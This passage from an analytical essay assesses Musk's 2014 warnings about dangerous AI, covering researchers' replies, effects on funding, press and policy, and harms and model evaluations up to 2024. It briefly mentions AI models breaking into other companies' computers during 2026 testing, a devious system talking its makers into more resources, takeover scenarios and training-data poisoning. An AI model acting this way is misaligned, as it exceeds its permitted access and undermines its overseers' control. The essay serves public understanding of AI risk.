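The limit on exact solutions is less reassuring than it looks, because people don't solve NP-hard problems exactly either. They find answers that are good enough, and a machine could become far better at that without breaking any mathematical rule. Dietterich also admitted that few computer scientists would claim to have found every shortcut.

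Dietterich knew of no system that had taken the fourth step, the only one he considered dangerous. He proposed limiting the resources that an automated designer can give to the things it designs. Some people feared that a devious system could talk its makers into giving it more. Dietterich said this made great science fiction, but that engineers limit the resources of new devices every day. That practice doesn't show that they could limit a system cleverer than they are, which is the case Bostrom had in mind. Dietterich's conclusion was fairly close to Bostrom's, that people should not let a system act on its own if they can neither understand nor control it.

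### The wrong thing to worry about

In the essay that provoked Musk's email, Jaron Lanier called the discussion of dangerous AI "a massive misdirection" that draws attention away from dangerous devices. He imagined that somebody finds a cheap way to 3D-print small drones that can kill people. Teenagers or terrorists might print them and send them out, or a self-directed program might take over the printers and do the same. Lanier thought the problem in both cases was the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, and that society has to stop killer drones from spreading whoever is behind them. He said technologists lost themselves in fantasies about AI because they didn't want to face that uncomfortable political problem.

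MIRI replied in a footnote that this was like saying humans rule the planet because of their actuators, not their intelligence. Russell replied on Edge that a very capable decision-maker with an internet connection would already have billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure to work through.

Lanier's thought experiment can't show that intelligence is unimportant, because the program in it does the same thing as the teenagers. The worry about superintelligence is that it would do something else, using actuators that nobody had thought to guard. His argument was stronger for less capable systems. Dietterich and Horvitz agreed in *Rise of Concerns About AI* that an autonomous program controlling financial markets, large weapons or machines that synthesise biological molecules could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent.

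Lanier also argued that AI had become a quasi-religious myth, in which people create a superior being and then wait in awe for it to take over. He had worked on some of the algorithms and did not object to them, but he thought the myth made people trust software too much. Netflix, he said, recommended films so confidently that viewers overlooked how few it offered. Recommendation systems also learn from people who already follow recommendations, so nobody can tell how much they measure taste and how much they create it. Lanier expected the result to be "mass incompetence", not the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. He also blamed the myth for the "AI winters", when researchers lose their funding after promising too much and disappointing people.

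Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, had the same fear. He had written in a 2013 post that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, and the post reached a wider audience after Musk likened developing AI to summoning a demon. Etzioni wrote that if unjustified fears led people to constrain AI, they might give up advances that would save lives.

Dafoe and Russell rejected this last argument when Etzioni repeated it in 2016, comparing it to telling engineers not to study meltdowns because nuclear power might one day be cheap. Bostrom expected enormous benefits from AI if people managed to control it, so he had hardly forgotten them. But Lanier and LeCun made a different point, about what exaggerated claims do to a field, and it applies quite well to a deadline like Musk's.

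Dietterich and Horvitz had their own list of things that deserved more attention. They first responded to the "luminaries" in January 2015, when Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that new technologies naturally create new anxieties. Two months later Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, reported Dietterich's view that mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks were more realistic dangers than machines running amok. By October the two men had settled on five kinds of near-term risk:

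- *Bugs.* AI software has programming errors like any other, and engineers don't know how to guarantee that a system trained on examples will behave properly in a situation it has never met.
- *Cyberattacks.* An attacker could change how a system behaves by tampering with its training data.
- *The Sorcerer's Apprentice.* A system may follow an instruction too literally. Told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, a self-driving car might do 125 miles an hour.
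- *Shared control.* People who take over suddenly from a machine may not know what is going on, which has already contributed to airline accidents.
- *Economic effects.* Automation may widen the gap between those who gain from it and those who lose.

The airport example is a small-scale case of the incomplete objective Russell described, and Dietterich and Horvitz noted that many stories about runaway superintelligence are variations on this problem. They proposed that a system should work out what people mean, check when it is unsure and always accept correction. Research on the near-term problem might therefore also help with the risk from superintelligence, which weakens the idea that the two compete for attention.

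MIRI thought much of this quarrel came from the word "AI", which researchers used for the narrow systems they worked on and Bostrom used for AGI. It wrote that nobody was asking whether Roombas and chatbots could take over the world. It compared a researcher who answered Bostrom by describing existing software to someone who hears about global warming and says it's snowing outside.

### A serious risk with no near date

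MIRI listed the confusion between how bad a risk is and how soon it will arrive among the three largest misunderstandings in the debate. A person can be very worried about an event without expecting it soon. Searle seems to have missed this even after reading *Superintelligence*, since his review described Bostrom as warning of an "impending apocalypse" with intelligent computers arriving "soon". Bostrom had said the opposite about when AGI would arrive. He expected the next stage, from AGI to superintelligence, to be quick. MIRI compared this to believing that quantum computers will transform computer security very quickly once they exist, which implies nothing about when they will exist.

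Safety research may need to start early even if the danger is distant. If AGI is *A* years away and the research needed to make it safe takes *S* years, that research has to begin within *A* − *S* years. If *A* is 60 and *S* is 40, people can wait 20 years. If *A* turns out to be 30, they are already ten years late. Nobody knows *A*, so a cautious planner would use an early but plausible value rather than the most likely one. In MIRI's own example, learning that AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI were 250 years away. MIRI expected safety to lag behind because computer security usually does. Nobody studies how to secure a new capability until somebody has shown that it works, and security costs money without adding anything a customer can see.

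Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, had applied this reasoning in November 2014, within days of Musk's comment. He wrote that MIRI wanted more safety research because it expected *S* to be several decades, and "not because we think AGI is likely in the next decade or two". He thought the greatest risks from climate change were also several decades away, yet thousands of researchers and officials were working on them, compared with a handful on AI safety. He wouldn't call progress in AI exponential because most branches of the field have no long-running measure of it. Computer chess is an exception, with ratings that go back decades.

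Although Muehlhauser did not mention Musk's deadline, his answer is the clearest evidence that people could share Musk's fear and reject his timing, because MIRI had been worried about AI for much longer than Musk had. The weak part of the argument is *S*, because nobody had measured how long safety research would take or could be sure that work done decades early would apply to whatever system people eventually built. Ng's remark about not knowing how to work on the problem is an objection to this step.

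#### The founders of DeepMind

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, whom Musk had pointed to as having inside knowledge, answered early in 2015, when Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015), they agreed that progress was rapid and that everyone should take safety very seriously. But they wrote that some people had become too optimistic and were predicting that human-level AI "might be just around the corner", and added, "It's not." They expected it to take "a generation of talented researchers", and thought this would give the field some time to deal with the safety questions.

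They named nobody, so this may not have been a reply to Musk. But a generation is usually 20 to 30 years, so the company he had cited judged human-level AI to be much further off than his outer limit.

Hassabis answered Musk and Hawking more directly that September. Ahmed's *Google’s Demis Hassabis* reports that he told the BBC their concerns were valid and that people should debate them "now, decades before there's anything that's actually of any potential consequence". He worried about an unintended effect that designers had missed, and he called the *Terminator* films extremely unrealistic. Musk had been inclined to want regulation since October 2014, but Hassabis thought it was much too early because researchers would need perhaps another decade of experiments to know what to regulate. TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers* quotes him as saying that any technology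 people needed to worry about was "many, many decades away". When Hawking's warning came up at a television industry event, Hassabis said that human-level AI was many decades away, according to the Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?*.

These statements don't fit well with those of Legg, who had given human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028, only 13 years after Hassabis spoke of many decades. The two founders may have disagreed, and "a generation" may have been the compromise. Hassabis also had reasons to sound calm, since he worked for Google and was talking to reporters who kept asking about killer robots. His answers are good evidence that DeepMind's founders did not all expect danger by 2024, but weaker evidence of what he would have said in private.

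Mustafa Suleyman was the most dismissive of the three. Consumerist's *Google* (2015) reported that at a machine-learning event in June 2015 he called the idea of robots rising up to kill everyone "preposterous" and complained that the *Terminator* story had taken over the whole discussion. These remarks resemble Brooks's, but Suleyman was rejecting the film version of the risk and still supported safety research. He had co-written the Edge essay a few months earlier, and he and his co-founders had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on keeping AI beneficial.

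#### Horvitz and LeCun

News coverage also made Horvitz's position sound simpler than it was. In January 2015 he said of the fear that people might lose control of some kinds of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The BBC headlined its report *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*, which turned his opinion into a flat assurance. Gates warned about AI on Reddit the same week, and The Robot Report presented the two Microsoft men as contradicting each other.

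Horvitz and Gates both wanted safety work done. Horvitz thought people would keep control of AI because they would be "very proactive" about how they used it, so his optimism assumed that somebody would do this work. In an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, he said that expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747, but also that the stakes were high enough to justify time and effort even if the chance was small. Nine months after the BBC report, he and Dietterich wrote in *Rise of Concerns About AI* that computer scientists must keep investigating a possible loss of control, even if they judged the risks "to be very small and far in the future".

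LeCun answered in a similar way. He called the usual questions about superintelligence "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". When asked to explain further, he said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very distant, people still needed to think about it, design precautions and set guidelines, much as biologists had set up ethics panels in the 1970s before genetic engineering was widely used. He then agreed with Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, that there was "quite a bit of time".

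### The researchers who agreed with the warners

By the spring of 2015, several journalists had reported that AI researchers, unlike Musk and Hawking, were not worried. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that May with a list of researchers who were. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* includes only senior people in AI or machine learning who had made strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligence, or about a *singularity* in the near future, the point at which machines surpass people and begin to improve themselves. Alexander listed ten living researchers and added I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The table gives the views he quoted from the ten.

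| Researcher | View | Timing given |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Capable machines with the wrong objective could end the species | None |
| David McAllester | Machines that design better machines would be "incredibly dangerous" | Possibly a couple of decades, but nobody can really predict it |
| Hans Moravec | Robots will replace people as their heirs, which he welcomed | Human level by 2040, beyond it by 2050 |
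| Shane Legg | Superintelligence would come close to absolute power, so people should prepare | Human level in the mid-2020s |
| Steve Omohundro | Advanced systems will share certain basic drives, some of them dangerous | Perhaps "soon" |
| Murray Shanahan | Superintelligence is both an existential threat and an opportunity | None |
| Marcus Hutter | Competing programs might become vastly intelligent, and a single life might lose its value | Possibly this century |
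| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" | The next few decades, if trends continue |
| Richard Sutton | Future AIs "will not be under our control" | A significant chance within his listeners' lifetimes |
| Andrew Davison | Superhuman AI could change the world utterly | Perhaps 20 to 30 years |

The list disproves the claim that no serious researcher was worried, but it gives Musk's deadline almost no support. Most of the ten talked about decades or gave no date. Legg came closest, but he expected the risks to become practically important only after human-level AI arrived in the mid-2020s, slightly later than Musk's "10 years at most". McAllester passed on the estimate of between five and five hundred years that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used to give when people asked him for a date.

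Alexander collected names rather than taking a sample, so his list can't show how common these views were. It also mixes people who feared superintelligence with people who only expected it, and Moravec was looking forward to it. Russell offered some evidence that the worry was more widespread than it appeared. He reported that senior colleagues who had never expressed concern in public told him privately that the field needed to take the issue very seriously. His evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with the survey in which the most-cited authors gave a substantial chance of a bad outcome.

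One reader objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as astronomers who hope for life on Mars are more likely to study Mars. Alexander replied that critics couldn't dismiss both the researchers as biased and outsiders like Hawking as ignorant, because then nobody would be left to trust. Another reader answered that both groups might well be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is logically correct, but then the public would have no more reason to believe Brooks or Ng than to believe Musk.

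Alexander also argued that the two sides hardly disagreed. He said both thought that a few bright people should probably start on the problem, and that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The believers emphasised the first point and the sceptics the second. He thought they differed over when to start preparing, not over when human-level AI would arrive.

This describes Horvitz and LeCun well, but it doesn't fit Brooks, who expected to wait centuries and called worrying about evil AI "an immense waste of time", or Ng, who wouldn't join a committee. Slate Star Codex did identify one serious difference, over how fast the change would be once it began. Researchers could deal with each problem as it appeared if AI passed human level gradually, but they would need to have the answers ready if it went from roughly human to far beyond human in a short time. Alexander saw little sign that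 most of the researchers who had given opinions had considered a change that fast.

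## How did the warnings affect press coverage, research funding and policy?

The dated claims are harder to judge because people who hear a warning can act on it. If Musk's warning led to precautions that prevented a disaster, his forecast would look wrong. The warning could also have helped make the forecast come true by leading people to build powerful AI sooner.

The first possibility is only a limited excuse. Suppose the chance of a disaster within ten years would have been *p* without any warnings, and that precautions prompted by the warnings removed a fraction *r* of that chance. The chance of a decade without a disaster is then 1 − *p*(1 − *r*). If *p* is 10% and *r* is one fifth, the precautions raise the chance of a decade without a disaster only from 90% to 92%. If *p* is 95%, the confident reading of "10 years at most", the same precautions raise it from 5% to 24%. They would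 have to remove about 47% of the danger to raise it to 50%. So anyone who defends the confident reading by crediting the warnings has to show that the warnings had a very large effect.

### Press coverage

The New York Times was already writing much more about AI when the warnings began. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million of its articles, going back to 1986, for paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. (Horvitz is the Microsoft researcher who had answered the warnings.) The share of articles that discussed AI was lowest in 1995 and began to climb steeply in late 2009, five years before Musk's comment on Edge. By 2016 it was more than four times the 2009 figure, according to HackerNoon's summary of the study.

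Fear of losing control of AI also grew, appearing in more than three times as large a share of AI articles as in the 1980s. The warnings contributed, since one of the articles that Fast and Horvitz quote, from 2015, explains why Musk and Hawking were worried. But another dates from 2009, when a group of computer scientists debated whether some AI research should have limits. Horvitz had co-chaired the AAAI panel behind that debate, so AI researchers had put the fear in the newspaper years before Musk did.

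These figures are rough because the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if even one of the three workers saw it. When they checked that rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs counted were false positives. But they also found a similar rise in Reddit posts between 2010 and 2015, so the trend probably wasn't limited to one newspaper. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years.

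Musk still appeared often in AI coverage several years later. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British news outlets for the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. That is a large share for one person, but it doesn't measure how far his warning had spread, because a reporter might have mentioned him for his cars or companies.

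The rest of the count suggests that industry news, not doom, was the main story. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, ranging from running shoes to sex robots. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, while academics were used as sources about half as often. The institute's later article, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, described the coverage as generally positive. Musk and Altman still dominated media attention to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the media-monitoring company CARMA.

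### Hawking in the policy documents

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, has made the most detailed case that the warnings reached governments. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) compiles a chronology of what prestigious commentators told the press about AI between 2014 and 2018, and traces those statements into policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos called these commentators "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field who speak with authority about another. Galanos concluded that they had shaped the view of AI as an existential threat while AI experts were largely absent from the debate, and recommended that governments bring more AI experts into policymaking. Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), adds that 2016 proposals for regulating AI and robots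 often cited Hawking.

This kind of tracing is good evidence of what officials read and quoted, but weaker evidence of what they decided, because an official can quote Hawking and then write rules on an unrelated matter, such as driverless cars. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* dates the change in policy much later. It reports that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, adopted the language of existential risk in September 2023, but she took her words from an open letter of that year rather than from Hawking.

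Both accounts could be right. Hawking's name may have helped get AI onto the agenda in 2016, but officials then concentrated on more immediate problems. By the time governments took the risk of extinction seriously, ChatGPT had been out for almost a year and the warnings were coming from leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies. Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The warnings of 2014 probably deserve little of the credit for this attention.

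### The open letter and Musk's $10 million

The warnings had a clearer effect on research funding. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and on 11 January it released an open letter. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by then, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the number of signatures later passed 11,000.

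The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was much milder than its reputation suggests. It mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence and gives no timeline. It called for research on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls" and attached a list of projects that people could start immediately. This was mild enough for people who thought Musk was badly wrong to sign, and several did. LeCun, Horvitz and Etzioni signed, as did Musk, Hawking, Wozniak and all three founders of DeepMind.

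Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) recorded that more than a dozen news outlets covered the letter. Some of the letter's mildness was lost in the coverage. By December, Autoblog's *For some reason Elon Musk was named a Luddite this year* (2015) was describing a letter "warning of the dangers of artificial intelligence", though it added that the signatories had also cited benefits.

On 15 January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, most of it for technical work on AI and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics (CSER, 2015). Musk decided to give after seeing how many leading researchers had signed the institute's open letter, according to its own account, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). *Request for proposals for Musk FLI AI research grants*, a post on a forum for effective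 altruists, partly credited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which is also plausible.

Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants, and on 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. (The institute's later page on the *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.) Three projects were about how an AI system could learn what people want by watching what they do, which addresses the problem of incomplete objectives that Russell had described. MIRI received money to study how to keep a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values, and AI Impacts to study when human-level AI might arrive. Dietterich, who had thought bugs and cyberattacks more pressing than runaway machines, won a grant to study how a system can recognize situations its designers never anticipated.

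Tegmark, the institute's president, told Bloomberg that all the investment until then had gone into making systems more intelligent (Malay Mail, 2015). The new $7 million did little to change that balance. McKinsey estimated that large technology companies spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016 (quoted in Galanos). Spread over three years, $7 million is roughly one ten-thousandth of that amount per year.

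Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that added $1,186,000 to Musk's money, noted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the grant winners. Some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, possibly because the institute had advised finalists to ask for less than $100,000 and the paperwork was long for that amount. Deep learning is the method behind ChatGPT and its successors, so its under-representation limits how much the first grants could have done to make the systems of 2024 safer.

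Their effect on people may have been larger. Open Philanthropy considered the competition the first formal call for proposals in the field, and the first attempt to pay mainstream academics to work on it. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, later managed Open Philanthropy's programme on the risks of advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who helped review the first applications, later co-founded Anthropic.

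Hawking claimed some credit for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million project of four universities that he opened in October 2016. According to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he recalled that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and said he was "very glad that someone was listening to me". He was being gracious, so the remark is weak evidence that his 2014 article led to the centre's funding.

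### OpenAI as a safeguard and as an accelerant

OpenAI, which Musk and Altman announced in December 2015 and co-chaired, is the most important institution to come out of this period. Its backers pledged a total of a billion dollars, which Autoblog described as an endowment. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that as a non-profit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others.

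OpenAI's founders intended it as a safeguard. Altman reasoned that AI was unstoppable and that someone other than Google should build it first. As a non-profit, OpenAI had no shareholders to satisfy, so it could share its results and slow down when a system looked dangerous. The founders also wanted to keep one company from controlling the most powerful technology in the world.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that AI development cannot be slowed. If it could be, another ambitious laboratory would make the problem worse, because each one has to worry that the others will finish first. The part of the argument about shareholders stopped applying in 2019, when OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* dates the recent rapid development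 of AI from that release, and lists OpenAI among several companies that have said they intend to build superintelligence.

Some of this would have happened without OpenAI. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that ChatGPT uses, in 2017, and Google had a capable chatbot that it was reluctant to release. OpenAI did more to speed up the public race, by showing how much language models improve with size and then making one widely available. Google would probably have moved more slowly without a rival.

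OpenAI also did real safety work, and one example shows why the two views are hard to separate. Paul Christiano, who led one of the projects Musk funded, later joined OpenAI. In 2017 he and colleagues there and at DeepMind trained systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred, in an attempt to get machines to do what people want without having to write the objective down. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT, which made it more polite and less likely to help with crimes, but also far more useful and therefore more popular.

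OpenAI improved the odds of a safe outcome only if it sped up safety research by more years than it sped up AGI. Nobody has measured either effect, but the evidence that it sped up powerful AI is stronger because it includes a specific product and date. If AI capable of serious harm existed by the latest date Musk predicted, OpenAI, which he helped found, may be part of the reason.

### The complaint that alarm would stop progress

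The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, worried about the opposite effect. Its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanical looms, goes to what it considers the worst attempt to hold back technology. ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees on 21 December, listing "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse first and campaigners for a ban on killer robots second. Both nominations arguably covered Musk, Hawking and Wozniak, who had all signed the weapons letter.

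ITIF (2016) reported in January that AI alarmists had won its Luddite Award with 27% of a public vote. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, said that Musk and Hawking were not personally Luddites, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk. He complained that lines like "summoning the demon" frighten politicians and the public, who then support less research. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the awards "dumb" and argued that not all innovation is good.

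Atkinson's prediction was wrong. According to McKinsey figures quoted by Galanos, outside investors put more than three times as much money into AI in 2016 as in 2013. The warnings may even have increased investment. Galanos cites marketing research which found that bad publicity can increase sales of a little-known product because more people hear about it. A warning that AI might soon outthink humanity also suggests that AI could soon become extremely powerful, and some investors probably paid more attention to that than to the danger.

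### The complaint that catastrophe crowds out present harms

Lanier had called the discussion a misdirection in 2014, and others later pointed to problems they considered more urgent. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru went to the field's main conference in 2016 and counted six Black people among an estimated 8,500 attendees. In a Facebook post that Galanos reprints, she wrote that she worried about "groupthink, insularity and arrogance in the AI community" rather than machines taking over the world. She feared that the technology would help a few people and harm a great many. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues.

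Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how much they would matter.

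The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce the corresponding ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase could easily be due to chance. Every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

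One result supported the critics, but it was probably a fluke. In the second study, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The larger third study, with 4,800 participants, found a slight change in the other direction.

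The experiments count against the claim that readers can hold only one worry at a time, but they don't show what happened to institutions. A reader can add a worry without dropping another, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. Gebru's complaint was about who gets to build AI and what they pay attention to. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from hearing Musk's warnings for ten years.

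Some evidence suggests that talk of extinction has little effect on the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to get people to act.

### What would have happened anyway

The boom in AI did not depend on the warnings. Deep learning was producing results that companies could sell, and press interest had been rising since 2009. Some of the funding for AI safety would probably have come without the warnings too. Bostrom's institute, MIRI and CSER all existed before Musk spoke publicly about AI, and £1 million of the 2015 grants went to the two institutes at Oxford and Cambridge. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority by March 2015. It thought that some of the projects that won grants would fairly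 likely have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. Musk's gift therefore seems to have made the field grow sooner and become more respected among academics than it otherwise would have.

Even Musk's donation resulted more from his worry and his wealth than from his public statements. He could have read Bostrom, attended the Puerto Rico conference and given the same amount without ever warning the public about AI. The same is true of OpenAI, which he and Altman planned in private. Hawking had no fortune to give, so his influence had to come from what he said. The policy documents that cite him are the best evidence that public statements alone had an effect.

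Musk's deadline of five or ten years seems to have had hardly any influence on research funding. Neither the open letter nor the grant announcement mentions it. Open Philanthropy's explanation for funding the research said only that AI might match people at a wide range of mental tasks "sometime this century", which is much closer to Hawking's timescale than to Musk's.

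## Did something seriously dangerous happen within Musk's ten years?

By mid-November 2024, when Musk's ten years ended, no general AI system had caused a disaster or escaped from its makers. So he was wrong if he meant that something terrible would happen. If he meant that AI able to do serious harm would exist, he was probably wrong too, but perhaps by less than a year. He was probably right if he meant only that the risk would stop being negligible. The events most like the one he described came in 2026, when AI models broke into other companies' computers during testing.

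### November 2019

In November 2019 the most impressive AI programs were still built for narrow tasks. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players at the strategy game StarCraft II, but it could not play other games, such as draughts. The closest to a general system was GPT-2, a language model, meaning a program that learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word. It could write a convincing start to a news story and answer some questions, but its writing often became incoherent after a paragraph or two.

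OpenAI had held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model on 5 November, about a week before Musk's five years were up, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A leading laboratory's serious worry about a fairly general system counts slightly in Musk's favour, but the worry was mostly about misleading text, and even that had hardly appeared. The five-year figure is wrong on the event and capability readings, and also on the risk reading unless a tiny chance is enough.

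The best-known death from those years occurred in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and that it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. Driving software is narrow AI, which Musk excluded from his warning, and the accident fits Dietterich and Horvitz's worry about people sharing control with a machine far better than it fits his.

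The case for counting narrow AI is much stronger in Myanmar. In 2017 the army there killed thousands of Rohingya people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. The head of a United Nations inquiry said in 2018 that social media, which in Myanmar meant Facebook, had played a determining role in spreading hatred. Facebook's software chose which posts people saw, so narrow AI plausibly contributed to mass killing before Musk's five-year mark. It was hardly a main cause, because people wrote the posts and the army carried out the attacks.

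### Harm by November 2024

Musk set no threshold for "seriously dangerous", so any verdict has to use someone else's. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets a much lower threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

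The fraud against Arup, a British engineering company, falls well short of both. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million, a fortieth of California's figure. Deepfake software is narrow, and human criminals picked the victim and took the money.

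Companion chatbots are different because they run on large language models, which can talk about almost anything. A Belgian man died by suicide in 2023 after talking for about six weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after growing attached over months to a character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, three weeks before Musk's limit. Suicide usually has several causes, so it is hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed. These cases involve general-purpose AI, and nobody was using it as a weapon. But even if the chatbots were largely to blame, far fewer than 50 such deaths were known by November 2024.

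AI in military targeting may have contributed to many more deaths. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although the army knew that about 10% of the names were mistakes. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on it. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

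If the officers were right, the deaths would easily pass California's threshold and might pass OpenAI's. But Lavender was narrow AI that only scored people by how much they resembled known militants, and human commanders decided how many civilians a strike could kill. The cases that involved general-purpose AI were too small, so Musk's claim fails on the event reading unless a reader ignores his remark in brackets about narrow AI.

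### What the systems of 2024 could have done

If Musk's warning is read as being about capability, it has to be judged by tests, because a system can be dangerous without having hurt anyone. By 2024 the leading developers were testing their own models for dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports grades for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT that year, in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the ability to act autonomously, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model was borderline medium for persuasion and low for the other three. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that scored high could not be released until safeguards had lowered its score to medium.

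In September 2024, two months before Musk's ten years ended, OpenAI released the first version of its next important model, o1, which reasons at length before it answers. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, OpenAI rated o1 medium for biological and chemical harm and for persuasion. The biological rating was one level higher than that of the model released four months earlier, but medium was still the second of four levels.

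OpenAI gave these ratings to its own product, and the same critique points out that its chief executive can override every safety recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is more independent. It was written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from 30 countries. Russell and Dietterich, who had argued about superintelligence in 2015, were both senior advisers. The writing ended on 5 December 2024, three weeks after Musk's ten-year limit, so the report is well timed for judging his claim.

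The experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but they disagreed widely about the next several years. Seven months earlier, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had called such scenarios hypothetical because no existing system had exhibited them.

Bengio added a note before the full report came out in January, because OpenAI had published results for o3. The model beat many human experts on some tests of programming and science, and did well on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had thought out of reach. He wrote that there was no information yet to confirm or rule out major new risks.

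Developers raised their own risk assessments a few months later. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as high risk for biology for a similar reason. Both companies called this a precaution, and neither had shown that its model could do so much harm. On the best evidence from 2024, the capability reading was false when the ten years ended, though on the developers' more cautious view it may have become true six to eight months later.

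### Whether the risk was still negligible

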